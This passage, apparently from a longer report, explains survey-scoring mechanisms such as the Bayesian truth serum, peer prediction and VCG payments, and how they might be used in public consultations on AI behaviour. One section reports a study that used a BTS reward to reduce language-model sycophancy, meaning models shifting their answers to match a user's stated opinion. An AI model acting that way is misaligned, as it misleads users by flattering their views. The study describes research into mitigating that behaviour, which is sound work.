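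The shared fact can be how common an opinion is, so the mathematics doesn't require moral truths. Suppose people don't know whether 10% or 50% of the population would say yes to lock-picking, and they give the 50% case a probability of 0.375. People who would say yes treat their own view as evidence and raise that probability to 0.75. They then expect a peer to say yes with probability 0.75 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.4. People who would say no lower it to 0.25 and expect a peer to say yes with probability 0.2. The example uses these figures throughout.

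But this kind of signal disappears once people know how common the opinion is. If a reliable poll shows that 25% of people say yes, everyone expects a peer to say yes with probability 0.25, whatever their own opinion. Under the peer truth serum, either answer then earns 1 on average, so the score gives nobody a reason to be honest.

Asking a series of questions doesn't solve the problem if people can tell which answers are popular. Suppose 90% of people would say yes to half the questions and 10% would say yes to the other half, and everybody knows which half is which. Two honest people agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on the same question and 0.5 on different questions, so each scores the difference, 0.32. Someone who always gives the popular answer matches an honest peer with probability 0.9 on the same question and 0.5 on different questions, and so scores 0.40.

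An organiser can reduce this problem by asking about unfamiliar cases and keeping early results secret. Reducing it is hardest on well-known controversies, where dissenters already know they are outnumbered.

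## The Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

The original form of peer prediction works only if the organiser already knows what participants believe about one another. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which Drazen Prelec of MIT introduced in 2004, avoids this requirement by asking them. Each participant answers a multiple-choice question and then predicts what percentage of participants will choose each answer. She earns more if her answer is more common than the group predicted, and if her predictions are accurate.

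### The score

Let x̄ₖ be the share of participants who give answer k, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) Someone who gives answer k and predicts a share yⱼ for each answer j scores

log(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ · log(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

The first term, the information score, is positive if answer k is more common than the group predicted. The second term contains the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses the prediction score's weight α, which must be above zero.

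Suppose 100 people say whether a chatbot should tell users when it disagrees with their moral views. Thirty say yes, and they predict on average that 33% of participants will agree with them. The other 70 say no and predict that 16% will say yes. With natural logarithms and α = 1, the scores are:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 30% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 20% | 78% |
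| Information score | +0.41 | −0.11 |
| Prediction score of people who gave this answer | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Answering yes earns more than answering no, although most people said no. When α is 1, all participants' scores add up to zero, so the 30 people who said yes together gain what the other 70 lose.

### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The people who said no would have scored better by saying yes, but they could not have known that beforehand. Someone who holds the "no" view expects 84% of participants to say no. She also realises that people who hold the "yes" view will predict a lower percentage, which brings the group's prediction below 84%, so she expects "no" to be more common than predicted. Someone who holds the "yes" view likewise expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, even though she knows she is in the minority.

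The lock-picking example, in which people thought that either 10% or 50% of the population would say yes, gives exact figures. If the group is large and everyone else is honest, the expected information scores are:

| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer is yes | +0.24 | −0.21 |
| Honest answer is no | −0.43 | +0.03 |

The organiser doesn't need to know any of these beliefs to calculate the scores.

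The general proof uses Bayes' rule. Let ω be the actual split of opinion, in which a share ωₖ holds view k, and take a peer who holds view s. Then

ωₖ / Pr(k | s) = Pr(ω | k, s) / Pr(ω | s).

The left side is the actual share of answer k divided by the peer's prediction of it. The right side is the factor by which the peer's belief in the actual split would change if she learned that one more person held view k. The information score is the average logarithm of this factor over all peers. A participant's answer therefore works like a forecast of the split, scored by a proper scoring rule, and only her honest answer gives the forecast she believes.

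The Bayesian truth serum depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's, and there is good evidence that they do. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing to wear it gave higher estimates of how many others would. But as with the peer truth serum, a reliable poll would remove the incentive to be honest, since either answer would then score zero.

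### What the proof assumes

The proof needs a large sample. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people, who think there is a 70% chance that 80% of the population holds some view and a 30% chance that only 10% does. Someone who holds the view expects a total score of −0.45 if she admits it and +0.30 if she denies it. A consultation with a thousand people is probably large enough, but the number needed depends on what participants believe, so an organiser can't work it out in advance. A single careless prediction of 0% for an answer that others give can also break the formula, because the predictor's score becomes minus infinity and the group's geometric mean for that answer falls to zero.

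Like other peer-prediction methods, BTS relies on everyone else being honest. If everybody says no and predicts that everyone else will too, they all score zero, and nobody gains by being the only honest one.

The common prior is the assumption most likely to fail in a public consultation. It requires that people's predictions of others' answers differ only because their own answers differ, but those predictions also depend on where people live and whom they talk to.

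Suppose half the public lives in cities, where 50% would say yes to the question about moral disagreement, and half lives in the countryside, where 10% would. The overall figure is 30%. People in the countryside assume that everyone thinks as their neighbours do, so they predict 10%. People in cities predict 30% because they know the overall figure, and they also know what the countryside will predict. The geometric means of the predictions are 17% for yes and 79% for no, so a city resident expects +0.55 for saying yes and −0.13 for saying no, whatever she thinks herself.

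City residents who hold the "no" view therefore have an incentive to lie. If they all do, the developer records 55% support instead of 30%. They still have that incentive after city residents adjust their predictions to 55%, because "yes" then scores +0.85 and "no" scores −0.35. City residents can gain this way because they know what another community gets wrong about them.

An organiser could score each community separately and ask people to predict only their own community's answers, but she would then have to know which divisions matter, and each sample would be smaller. Witkowski and Parkes have another method that works without a common prior, but it requires people to make predictions both before and after they form their opinion. They point out that this rules out opinion polls, because people already have opinions when they arrive.

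Researchers could easily check whether participants start from similar beliefs, because BTS already collects their predictions. Lehmann found no study that reported this check, and notes that public datasets often show large differences.

BTS also needs a fixed list of answers. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of how people judge fairness in algorithms, paid a $5 "honesty bonus" to the 10% of participants with the highest scores on a multiple-choice question. Another question asked for a fair risk score as a number, so the researchers instead rewarded detailed and persuasive reasons.

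### A version for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes designed a robust version of BTS for groups of three or more. Participants still give a yes-or-no answer and a prediction. To score participant i, the organiser picks a second participant j and a third participant k. She takes j's prediction yⱼ and moves it up if i said yes or down if i said no:

y′ = yⱼ + δ for yes, and y′ = yⱼ − δ for no, where δ is the smaller of yⱼ and 1 − yⱼ.

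She then treats y′ as a forecast of whether k will say yes and scores it with the quadratic rule from the previous section. She scores i's own prediction in the same way and adds the two scores.

In the lock-picking example, suppose j says yes and predicts 40%. The forecast becomes 80% if i says yes and 0% if she says no. If i knew j's answer, she would put the chance that k says yes at 47.5% if her own honest answer is yes and at 35% if it is no. Under the quadratic rule, people want the forecast closest to what they believe. Since 47.5% is closer to 80% and 35% is closer to 0%, honesty is best in both cases. It is also best if j says no, so i doesn't need to see j's answer.

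This works because j's prediction always lies between what i would believe with a "yes" opinion and what she would believe with a "no" opinion. The common prior guarantees that, and the method fails without it. In the city and countryside example, suppose i lives in a city and j comes from the countryside and predicts 10%. Answering yes gives i a forecast of 20%, and answering no gives her 0%. She believes 30%, so she should say yes whatever her opinion. If j comes from a city, both answers score the same, so on average i does better by lying when her opinion is no.

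The robust version always gives scores between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money, and it can score a prediction of 0%. It handles only yes-or-no questions, but later researchers extended the idea to questions with more than two possible answers.

### Choice matching

Choice matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues published in 2019, is easier to explain. Each participant answers the main question, which nobody can check, and a second question, which the organiser can. Her payment depends partly on the accuracy of her own second answer and partly on the average accuracy of the second answers from everyone who gave the same main answer. She should therefore choose the main answer whose group she expects to do best on the second question. If people who share her view also tend to share her beliefs about the second question, she will expect the group that gave her honest answer to do best.

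Suppose the main question is whether a chatbot should give medical advice, and the second question is what share of its medical answers doctors will find accurate in an audit next month. People who say yes forecast 90% on average, and people who say no forecast 60%. Someone who believes the figure is 90% wants to be in the group that says yes, because she expects the other group's forecasts to do badly.

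The method requires this link between the two questions, though it doesn't require a common prior. As Lehmann reports, Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) asked residents of Warsaw how much they would pay for new solar panels, then how much of a budget of 1,000 zloty they would give to reforestation. For the method to work, participants had to believe that people who would pay more for panels would also give more to reforestation. Only 54% believed this, and 25% believed the opposite. Participants also reported understanding the survey less well when it used choice matching, even though the method was designed to be simple.

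For the second question, people could instead predict how many will say yes to the first, but this would bring back the problem with city residents. Most of the people who say yes live in cities and predict the overall figure correctly, so a city resident who holds the "no" view would do better by saying yes and joining their group.

### What happened in experiments

Weaver and Prelec tested BTS on a question where they could detect false answers. They gave people a list of items, such as historical figures, scientific terms and brands, and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. In the first experiment, BTS participants with scores in the top third won $25 each. In the comparison group, the researchers asked people to be honest and gave $25 each to a random third. Some participants in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In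 the second experiment, the researchers paid people for each answer according to its score, showed them the payment straight away, and raised the reward for claiming an item to 25 cents.

The table shows how often people claimed to recognise invented items:

| | Asked to be honest | Asked to be honest, but paid per item claimed | BTS | BTS, but paid per item claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (133 people) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
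| Experiment 2 (117 people) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

In the first experiment, BTS participants recognised 57% of the real items, about the same as the comparison group's 58%, so they were not just saying no to everything. BTS also did better than a signed oath in a fourth experiment, in which 70 people earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Those who had sworn to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under BTS.

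Dishonest answers also scored lower, even though the formula had no information about which items were real. In the first experiment, BTS participants scored about −1 on average for claiming an invented item and about +0.3 for denying it. But when Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who had been paid only to exaggerate, claiming an invented item scored higher than denying it, because false claims were more common than that group had predicted.

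In a fifth experiment, which is closer to a vote on policy, participants voted on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to a US arts agency. The donation got 44% of the vote when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but BTS determined a bonus. However, the experiment had only 114 people across four groups, and BTS was less successful in a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010). Lehmann reports that support there was 40% in real votes, 81% in hypothetical ones and 66% with BTS. BTS did no better than warning people about the bias, and it affected only women and people without experience of such studies.

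John, Loewenstein and Prelec also used BTS for potentially embarrassing questions in 2012, when they surveyed researchers about questionable practices in their own work. Instead of paying respondents, they promised to donate more to charity on a respondent's behalf if the answers were truthful.

More recent tests are less favourable. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to replicate an earlier finding that BTS changes people's answers to philosophical questions. They planned for 700 participants in four groups: BTS, ordinary pay, ordinary pay plus a bonus of the same size, and ordinary pay with the prediction task. The seven questions included whether torture is morally permissible. Answers under BTS did not differ significantly from answers under ordinary pay. They also found weak evidence that making predictions changes people's answers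 even without a reward, which would be a problem for BTS because it requires predictions.

Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) made people admit to less, the opposite of the expected effect, and paying half the bonus midway through to build trust did not help. Neville and Williams conclude that their results cast serious doubt on BTS as a remedy for answers people give to look good.

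Neither result rules out that BTS made some people more honest. People may have little reason to lie about philosophy in an anonymous survey, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. And if some participants agree with undesirable statements because they aren't paying attention, a reward that makes them more careful would lower agreement. But nobody has shown that either explanation is correct, and experiments on invented brands give developers little reason to trust BTS on moral questions.

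### The score, or the promise that honesty pays?

In most of these experiments, the researchers told participants that a formula would reward truthful answers but didn't explain how. Weaver and Prelec described it as a method invented by an MIT professor and published in the journal *Science*. John and colleagues told respondents that they didn't need to understand the formula. Prelec (2019) calls this the "intimidation" method in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*. Lehmann argues that such experiments test only whether people respond to the promise, since participants would probably behave the same way if the researchers never calculated a score.

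An experiment by Frank and colleagues (2017) supports this view. They asked people to flip coins and roll dice and report the results, and paid more for heads and high numbers. Telling people that they would earn more by being honest reduced the exaggeration. Showing them their scores after each answer had little further effect. But coins are a poor test of the formula, because everybody knows how often they land heads, so a person learns nothing about other people's results from her own.

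The best evidence that the score itself matters comes from two of Weaver and Prelec's experiments. In the second experiment, people who were also paid to exaggerate saw what each answer earned, and their false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items. In the third, the researchers didn't mention honesty. They told 27 people only that their payments would depend on their own answers and on earlier participants' answers. These people claimed 19% of the invented items overall, but by the last quarter of the survey their rate had fallen significantly below that of people in the second experiment who had been asked to be honest. The sample was small, and the experiment didn't test the full method. Participants made no predictions, and their payments came from scores fixed in the previous experiment, so they were learning to respond to scores that mostly honest people had set.

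None of this shows how many people understood the rule, but probably almost none did, because the usual instructions left it out. A fuller test comes from peer betting, a simpler relative of BTS in which participants bet on whether the share of others giving an answer will exceed a stated figure. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained the payments completely and never said that honesty was the best strategy. Lehmann reports that participants worked harder to find the right answer than people on flat pay, but less hard than people paid for being right. In a second study, peer betting led to 10% more admissions of breaking safety guidance on infectious disease, although people again said they understood less. A separate study of a very similar method found no effect.

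The promise that honesty maximises a person's expected score also holds only if the method's assumptions do, and Lehmann cites a study in which honest participants did not earn the most. A later section considers the drawbacks of relying on a score that is hard to explain in a public procedure.

Organisers could use the scores to decide whose answers to trust, without promising respondents anything. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, people with lower total scores claimed to recognise more invented items (a correlation of −0.60). Prelec also describes a pre-election survey of more than 4,000 Americans, in which the fifth with the lowest BTS scores were poor at predicting their own votes.

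### Training language models with the score

In August 2026, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used BTS to make language models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to adapt their answers to what a user seems to believe. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, they gave a model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion. For each question, they sampled 64 responses from the model, each containing an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They scored these responses against each other with BTS and trained the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones, without telling it which answers were correct.

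In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers worked about as well and took about one-eightieth of the computing power, so the BTS method makes most sense when nobody has correct answers to train on.

The results were weaker for the four other models tested. Only one became significantly less sycophantic on the same questions, and only with one of the two prompts. No training run was repeated.

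It is also unclear why the method works. Training on the information score alone made the model give the same answer to everything. Training on the prediction score alone worked nearly as well as the full formula, although that score doesn't depend on the answer. The robust version of BTS did not reduce sycophancy, but the peer truth serum did, even though its guarantee is weaker for a group of 64. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the results depend on giving rarer answers a higher reward, not on whether honesty is an equilibrium.

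The study shows that a BTS reward can change a model's behaviour, but it is not evidence about people. All 64 "respondents" were samples from one model with one prompt, so they shared the same starting beliefs, unlike a divided public. They didn't need to understand the score or believe a promise, because training changed the model directly. They also had nothing to gain from the group's answer. Even for models, the method favours what a model already believes and would preserve its mistakes.

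### Using surprise to choose the answer

BTS scores people, and an organiser can still count their answers in the ordinary way. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed using the same two questions to choose the group's answer. Under their "surprisingly popular" rule, the group adopts whichever answer is more common than participants predicted, even if most people chose another.

Prelec illustrates it with two questions about US state capitals:

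| | Said yes | Predicted to say yes | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | 67% | 77% | No (correct) |
| Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? | 64% | 59% | Yes (correct) |

Most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many people to say yes, because they know that others will choose the more famous city. As a result, "no" is more common than predicted.

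This reasoning assumes that there is a correct answer and that the people who know it also understand why others get it wrong. Prelec distinguishes such questions from ones whose true answer differs from person to person, such as how someone would vote in a referendum. He proves that the people who put the most confidence in the truth score highest, but the proof applies only when the full split of opinion is enough to establish a single objectively true answer.

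In the example at the start of this section, 30% said that a chatbot should tell users when it disagrees with their moral views, and the group had predicted about 20%. Under the surprisingly popular rule, the answer would be "yes", against the wishes of 70% of participants. Unless the 30% have noticed a moral fact that the rest have missed, the surprise shows only that people underestimated how many others held that view. The rule makes more sense for a factual premise, such as the first panel's claim that the model can inform adults accurately about legal risks, because a minority might know something about the model that most people don't.

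Using the rule to make a decision also gives people a reason to lie about their predictions. Someone who wants "yes" to win can help it by predicting that hardly anybody will say it.

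## When participants care about the decision more than the score

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum reward honesty only if participants want nothing but a high score. Lehmann notes that people behave very differently when they also care what happens with their answers, and that organisers then need different methods. A participant's outside stake is what she gains or loses from the collective decision itself.

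A panelist's stake in the decision causes trouble only when the answer she wants the group to adopt differs from her honest one. For example, the panelist who sells advice to climbers knows that the model is accurate about legal risks (proposition b), but she wants the panel to deny it.

### The honesty threshold

Let ΔS be the expected score, in dollars, that she loses by lying. Let P be the probability that her lie changes the group's answer, and V what that change is worth to her. Honesty is her best choice if

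ΔS > P · V.

Suppose 1,000 other people vote on b, each equally likely to say yes or no. Her vote changes the result only if the others tie, which happens with probability of about √(2/(1,000π)), or 2.5%. If a "no" is worth $1,000 to her, lying gains her $25 on average, so to deter her, the lie must cost her more than $25 in score.

The threshold depends heavily on how close she expects the vote to be:

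| What she expects of the other voters | Chance that her vote decides | Score difference needed for a $1,000 stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 others, each equally likely to say yes or no | 50% | $500 |
| 8 others, each equally likely to say yes or no | 27% | $273 |
| 1,000 others, each equally likely to say yes or no | 2.5% | $25 |
| 1,000 others, with a yes share that could be anything from 40% to 60% | 0.5% | $5 |
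| 1,000 others, each 55% likely to say yes | 0.02% | $0.17 |

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, build such a threshold into peer prediction. They require the expected payment for honesty to exceed that for lying by enough to offset any outside benefit from lying, and they calculate the cheapest payments that achieve this. If the organiser compares each person with one peer, the cheapest scheme pays people only when their answers match. With the figures from the lock-picking example, a $25 margin requires paying $175 when both answer yes and $75 when both answer no. Someone whose honest answer is yes then expects $70 from honesty and $45 from lying, and someone whose honest answer is no expects $60 from honesty and $35 from lying.

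The average payment is $62.50, so asking 1,000 people one question costs $62,500. This cost rises in proportion to the margin and falls when people's opinions are more closely related. In Jurca and Faltings's example, customers rate a plumber, and good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers while bad ones satisfy 15%. Each dollar of margin costs about $1.40 per person in that example, compared with $2.50 here.

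### Fifty people who vote together

When 1,000 people vote yes or no at random, the standard deviation of the yes total is about 16 votes. One person can rarely overcome that much variation, but a bloc of 50 usually can, because 50 votes is about three standard deviations.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 voters are climbing advisers who all know that b is true and all want the group to deny it. b fails about 5% of the time if they answer honestly and about 95% of the time if they all lie. By lying together, each adviser gains 90% of $1,000, or $900, on average and gives up $25 in score. To make honesty better for the bloc, the score difference would have to exceed $900. By the calculation above, that would cost $2.25 million for one question.

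The bloc has a weakness, because each member would rather leave the lying to the others. If the other 49 lie, a member's own vote changes the decision only about 0.7% of the time, so lying gains her $7 on average and costs her $25. Members will go along with the lie only if they are loyal, can check each other's answers, or can compensate each other. Keeping answers secret helps the organiser by making them harder to check. But a trade association with $100,000 at stake could refund every member's $25 and still come out about $89,000 ahead.

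A person who runs 50 fake accounts can make them all lie, but he has only one person's stake in the decision. If that stake is worth $1,000, he gains $900 by lying but gives up the $1,250 his accounts could have earned in scores by answering honestly. A bloc of real people is harder to deter because many people benefit from the lie.

No payment scheme can stop a coalition that includes everyone and can move money between its members. As Jurca and Faltings point out, such a coalition will give whichever answers earn the most in total, whether or not they are true. The defences they propose work only if collusion is limited in some way, for example because some people refuse to join on principle or because the colluders can't pay each other.

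### Deducting the stake from the payment

If the organiser knows what someone stands to gain from a decision, she can subtract it from their score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who is deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster related to the hall's owner about rain.

Suppose the mayor will choose the hall if the forecast is 50% or higher, and the forecaster gets $100 if the hall is chosen. The mayor pays the forecaster $1,000 times the quadratic score used in peer prediction. If the forecaster believes the probability is 40%, saying 50% lowers her score payment by $10 on average but earns her the $100. She will lie whenever she believes the probability is between about 18% and 50%.

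The remedy is to deduct $100 from the forecaster's pay whenever the mayor chooses the hall. Boutilier proves that any payment rule that makes honesty optimal must take this form, an ordinary proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. If the mayor estimates the benefit at only $80, the forecaster still has $20 to gain, and she lies if her belief is between about 36% and 50%. In general, if the decision maker knows each benefit to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. These lies do limited harm because they occur near the threshold, where the options are almost equally good for the decision maker.

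This works for a mayor who has one forecaster and knows the forecaster's family. In a public consultation, thousands of people have stakes that the organiser can't observe, and anyone who expected a deduction would have a reason to hide their stake.

### Charging people for their effect on others

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, named after three economists, make it safe for people to reveal their stakes. Each participant says what each option is worth to her in money. The organiser picks the option with the highest total and charges each person

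(the others' total for the option that would win without her) − (the others' total for the option that does win).

Suppose three people decide whether a model should answer questions about dangerous activities:

| | Value of answering | Value of refusing | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Ben | $30 | $0 | $10 |
| Cara | $0 | $70 | $0 |

Answering wins by $90 to $70. Without Ann, refusing would win by $70 to $30, so she pays the $40 that her participation costs the others. Without Ben, refusing would win by $70 to $60, so he pays $10. Cara doesn't change the result and pays nothing.

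Cara could win by claiming that refusing is worth $100 to her, but she would then pay $90 for something worth $70. Ann could escape her payment by claiming only $35, but refusing would win and she would lose her net gain of $20. In general, each person ends up with her own value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount that she can't affect. She therefore wants the option with the highest sum of her true value and the others' reported values, and the organiser will pick that option if she is honest. This makes the rule strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule it out, because people here can trade the decision against money.

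People can easily defeat VCG payments by colluding. If Ann and Ben both claim that answering is worth $200 to them, answering would still win if either claim were removed, so neither pays anything. They could do this even if answering were worth only $1 to each. Like other strategyproof rules, VCG payments also elicit what people want, not what they believe, so the developer would learn nothing about the model's accuracy from the climbing adviser's honest report. A later section discusses whether it is fair to let people pay for influence.

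### Applying the charges to model training

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied VCG payments to groups that share one model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores every possible answer. The developer trains the model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without payments, a group that gives every answer some value, but not all equally, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer. With VCG payments, each group does best by reporting its size and preferences honestly, whatever the others report. If errors in the reward models are no larger than ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying.

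To calculate each group's payment, the developer has to train another model without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these extra runs early or reusing models saved during the main run. Stopping early keeps the strict guarantee of honesty but can leave the developer paying a group, while reusing saved models loses the guarantee. In a test on versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, they simulated one group that valued harmlessness and another that valued humour. When a group overstated its size or exaggerated its disagreement with the other group, it got a model it liked better, but its charge rose by more than it gained.

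The mechanism in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) needs only comparisons from participants. A planner divides a task among N people, and each person's cost is a weighted sum of d features. The planner asks each person to compare K pairs of options, chosen to be as informative as possible, and estimates that person's weights from the answers. The planner then uses the estimates to divide the task and set the payments.

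Let ε be an error term that shrinks in proportion to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. With high probability, the method has these properties:

- **Truthfulness:** nobody gains more than ε by misreporting.
- **Participation:** an honest person loses no more than ε by taking part.
- **Efficiency:** if everyone is honest, the total cost is at most about Nε above the minimum.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain from lying. In a version with T rounds, the planner alternates between asking questions and acting on the answers. The total gain from lying grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average gain per round shrinks towards zero as T increases.

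The researchers simulated an electricity market in which households adjust their heating. After 1,000 comparisons per household, a household could gain up to 0.22 by overstating its costs when the planner paid households the costs they reported. None of the lies tested gained more than 0.03 under VCG payments.

Labelers would be harder to charge than these households. The annotators in the Community Alignment data averaged 57 comparisons each, far fewer than 1,000. Landolt and colleagues also assume they know how consistently each person picks the option she prefers. A labeler who chooses the cautious answer 73% of the time may care a little and choose carefully, or care a lot and choose carelessly. If she is twice as consistent as the developer assumes, the method will double its estimate of her stake, and other people's charges will be wrong too.

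### An experiment with real stakes

The best field evidence comes from *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2022). Hussam, Rigol and Roth asked 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, India, to rank themselves and their neighbours, in groups of about five, on profits, income and assets. They told half the groups that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that the person ranked highest would get extra tickets in a lottery for $100 grants. The correlation between the rankings and the true figures was 27% to 35% lower when grants were at stake, because people favoured themselves, their families and their friends.

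The researchers also promised to pay some groups for truthfulness, using the robust version of BTS to calculate the payments. They didn't explain the formula, but said honest people would earn about 100 rupees more on average, two-thirds of a day's wage. According to *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary from the poverty research centre J-PAL, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of the reports when grants were at stake. Letting neighbours see each other's rankings made little difference in that case. Masetto and Ubfal's *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs* reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

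So modest payments can outweigh a real outside stake, but this stake was small. Hussam and colleagues awarded only one extra ticket per ranking. In a group of five with 20 tickets each and one grant, an extra ticket is worth about 80 cents, less than half the promised $1.70. Participants didn't know how many tickets they could influence, though. The payments did little to improve what people said about themselves. That fits the honesty threshold, since most people probably value a grant for themselves more than one for a neighbour.

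### Scoring people who do not vote

An organiser could draw two random samples of people, scoring one on factual questions and letting the other vote. The scored group's answers wouldn't count towards the decision. The Indian experiment supports this approach, since people who had no influence over the grants gave more accurate rankings.

The objection is that a developer collects answers to use them. If the scored sample's answers determine b for everybody, the people in the sample have the same influence the voters had, and the same reason to lie. Telling them that their answers are only for research would then be deceptive.

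The organiser could instead use the scored sample only as a check. Suppose 70% of 300 scored respondents accept b, but only 45% of 1,000 voters do. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap between two random samples from the same public. The organiser would learn that either some voters answered strategically or the score made respondents think harder. But if a large gap automatically cancelled the vote, respondents who disliked the likely result would have a reason to create a gap.

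### Keeping the rule secret

People find it harder to lie usefully if they don't know how their answers affect the decision. Boutilier concludes that secrecy reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. Suppose the forecaster whose true estimate is 40% thinks the mayor's threshold could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Her best lie is then about 48%, which gains her $7 on average, compared with $90 when she knew the threshold. But she would misreport by a similar amount over a much wider range of beliefs than when she knew it.

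Secrecy is hard to defend in a public procedure, and the people with the largest stakes will try hardest to discover the rule. An organiser can openly get some of the same benefit by using chance. She could randomly divide 1,000 participants into ten panels of 100 and, after everyone has answered, pick one panel at random to decide. One person's chance of deciding the result falls from 2.5% to 0.8%. A bloc of 50, spread across the panels, changes the result about 40% of the time instead of 90%. However, 100 people represent the public less accurately than 1,000 do.

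### Paying more

Larger payments make lying more expensive, but the organiser doesn't know who has the largest stake, so she has to offer everyone enough to deter that person from lying. If one voter in 1,000 might have $100,000 at stake, the margin must be $2,500, and the cheapest scheme above would cost $6.25 million per question. Larger payments also give participants more reason to coordinate on whichever answers score best.

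Payment might also displace moral motives. Many people would feel bad about lying, which gives them a reason to be honest even without payment. Suppose someone could gain $25 on average by lying but would give up $30 to avoid feeling dishonest. Without any payment, she is honest. If the organiser offers a score that makes honesty worth $10 more, she may start to see her answer as a transaction, and her reluctance to lie may shrink to $10. Her reasons to be honest are then worth only $20, less than the $25 she gains by lying, so she lies. A small payment can therefore be worse than none, while a payment that made honesty worth over $25 more would work even if her moral motive disappeared.

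In the Indian experiment, payment didn't have this effect overall. J-PAL reports that it doubled accuracy even when no grants were at stake. But ranking neighbours by income is quite different from saying what an AI system should refuse to do, and people may regard payment for a moral judgment differently. Neville and Williams's finding that people admitted to less under BTS is compatible with displacement, but there are other possible explanations.

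The risk matters most where blocs are likely, because the defences against blocs rely partly on people who would be honest anyway. An organiser could test for the risk by leaving a random part of the sample unpaid and comparing how paid and unpaid participants answer factual questions that she can check later.

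## Discussion before the vote: when people share what they know honestly

Lotteries, medians and scores all use the opinions people already hold. But participants often know different things about an AI system, and they can pool that knowledge by talking before they vote. Economists usually model this discussion as "cheap talk", in which nobody can check the messages people send, and sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. The question is whether people share what they know honestly under these conditions.

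### A message that matters only when it helps

Suppose three panelists decide by majority whether a model should answer questions about drug doses. The model is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable on this subject. Each panelist tests it privately, and each test gives the right verdict 70% of the time. Someone who saw all three results would draw these conclusions:

| Good results out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
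|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is reliable | 7% | 30% | 70% | 93% |

All three want the model to answer if it is reliable and to refuse if it isn't, but they disagree about which mistake is worse. Two of them want at least a 5/6 chance that the model is reliable, so they need three good results. The third, Dana, is satisfied with a 1/6 chance, so she needs only one. All three know one another's thresholds. *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2017) used the same probabilities and thresholds in an experiment described below.

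Before the vote, each panelist announces her result. If all three are honest, the two cautious panelists outvote Dana, and the model answers only when all three report good results.

Suppose Dana's test went badly. Her announcement changes the decision only if both of the others report good results, because otherwise they vote no whatever she says. But if they both have good results, the model has a 70% chance of being reliable, and Dana wants it to answer, so she should announce a good result. She would also announce a good result if her test had gone well, so the others learn nothing from her announcement and should ignore it.

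The cautious panelists then have only their own two results. If both are good, the chance that the model is reliable is 84%, just above their threshold, so they let it answer. About one time in ten, Dana has a bad result that would have changed their minds.

A majority vote on a single question is strategyproof, but discussion before the vote brings back the incentive to mislead, because what the cautious panelists want now depends on what Dana tells them.

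*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) examines whether jurors vote honestly in a straw poll, a non-binding vote held before the real one. If the jurors would always agree after sharing everything they know, honest voting in the poll is an equilibrium under any voting rule. If they know each other's preferences and would sometimes still disagree, no voting rule makes honest voting in the poll an equilibrium.

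### When people don't know each other's preferences

Dana can lie safely because she knows the other two are cautious. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, show that someone in her position may be honest if she doesn't know this.

Suppose each panelist is cautious with probability q and relaxed, like Dana, otherwise, and only she knows which. Take a relaxed panelist whose test went badly, and assume that the others report honestly. Under majority rule, her report matters in two situations:

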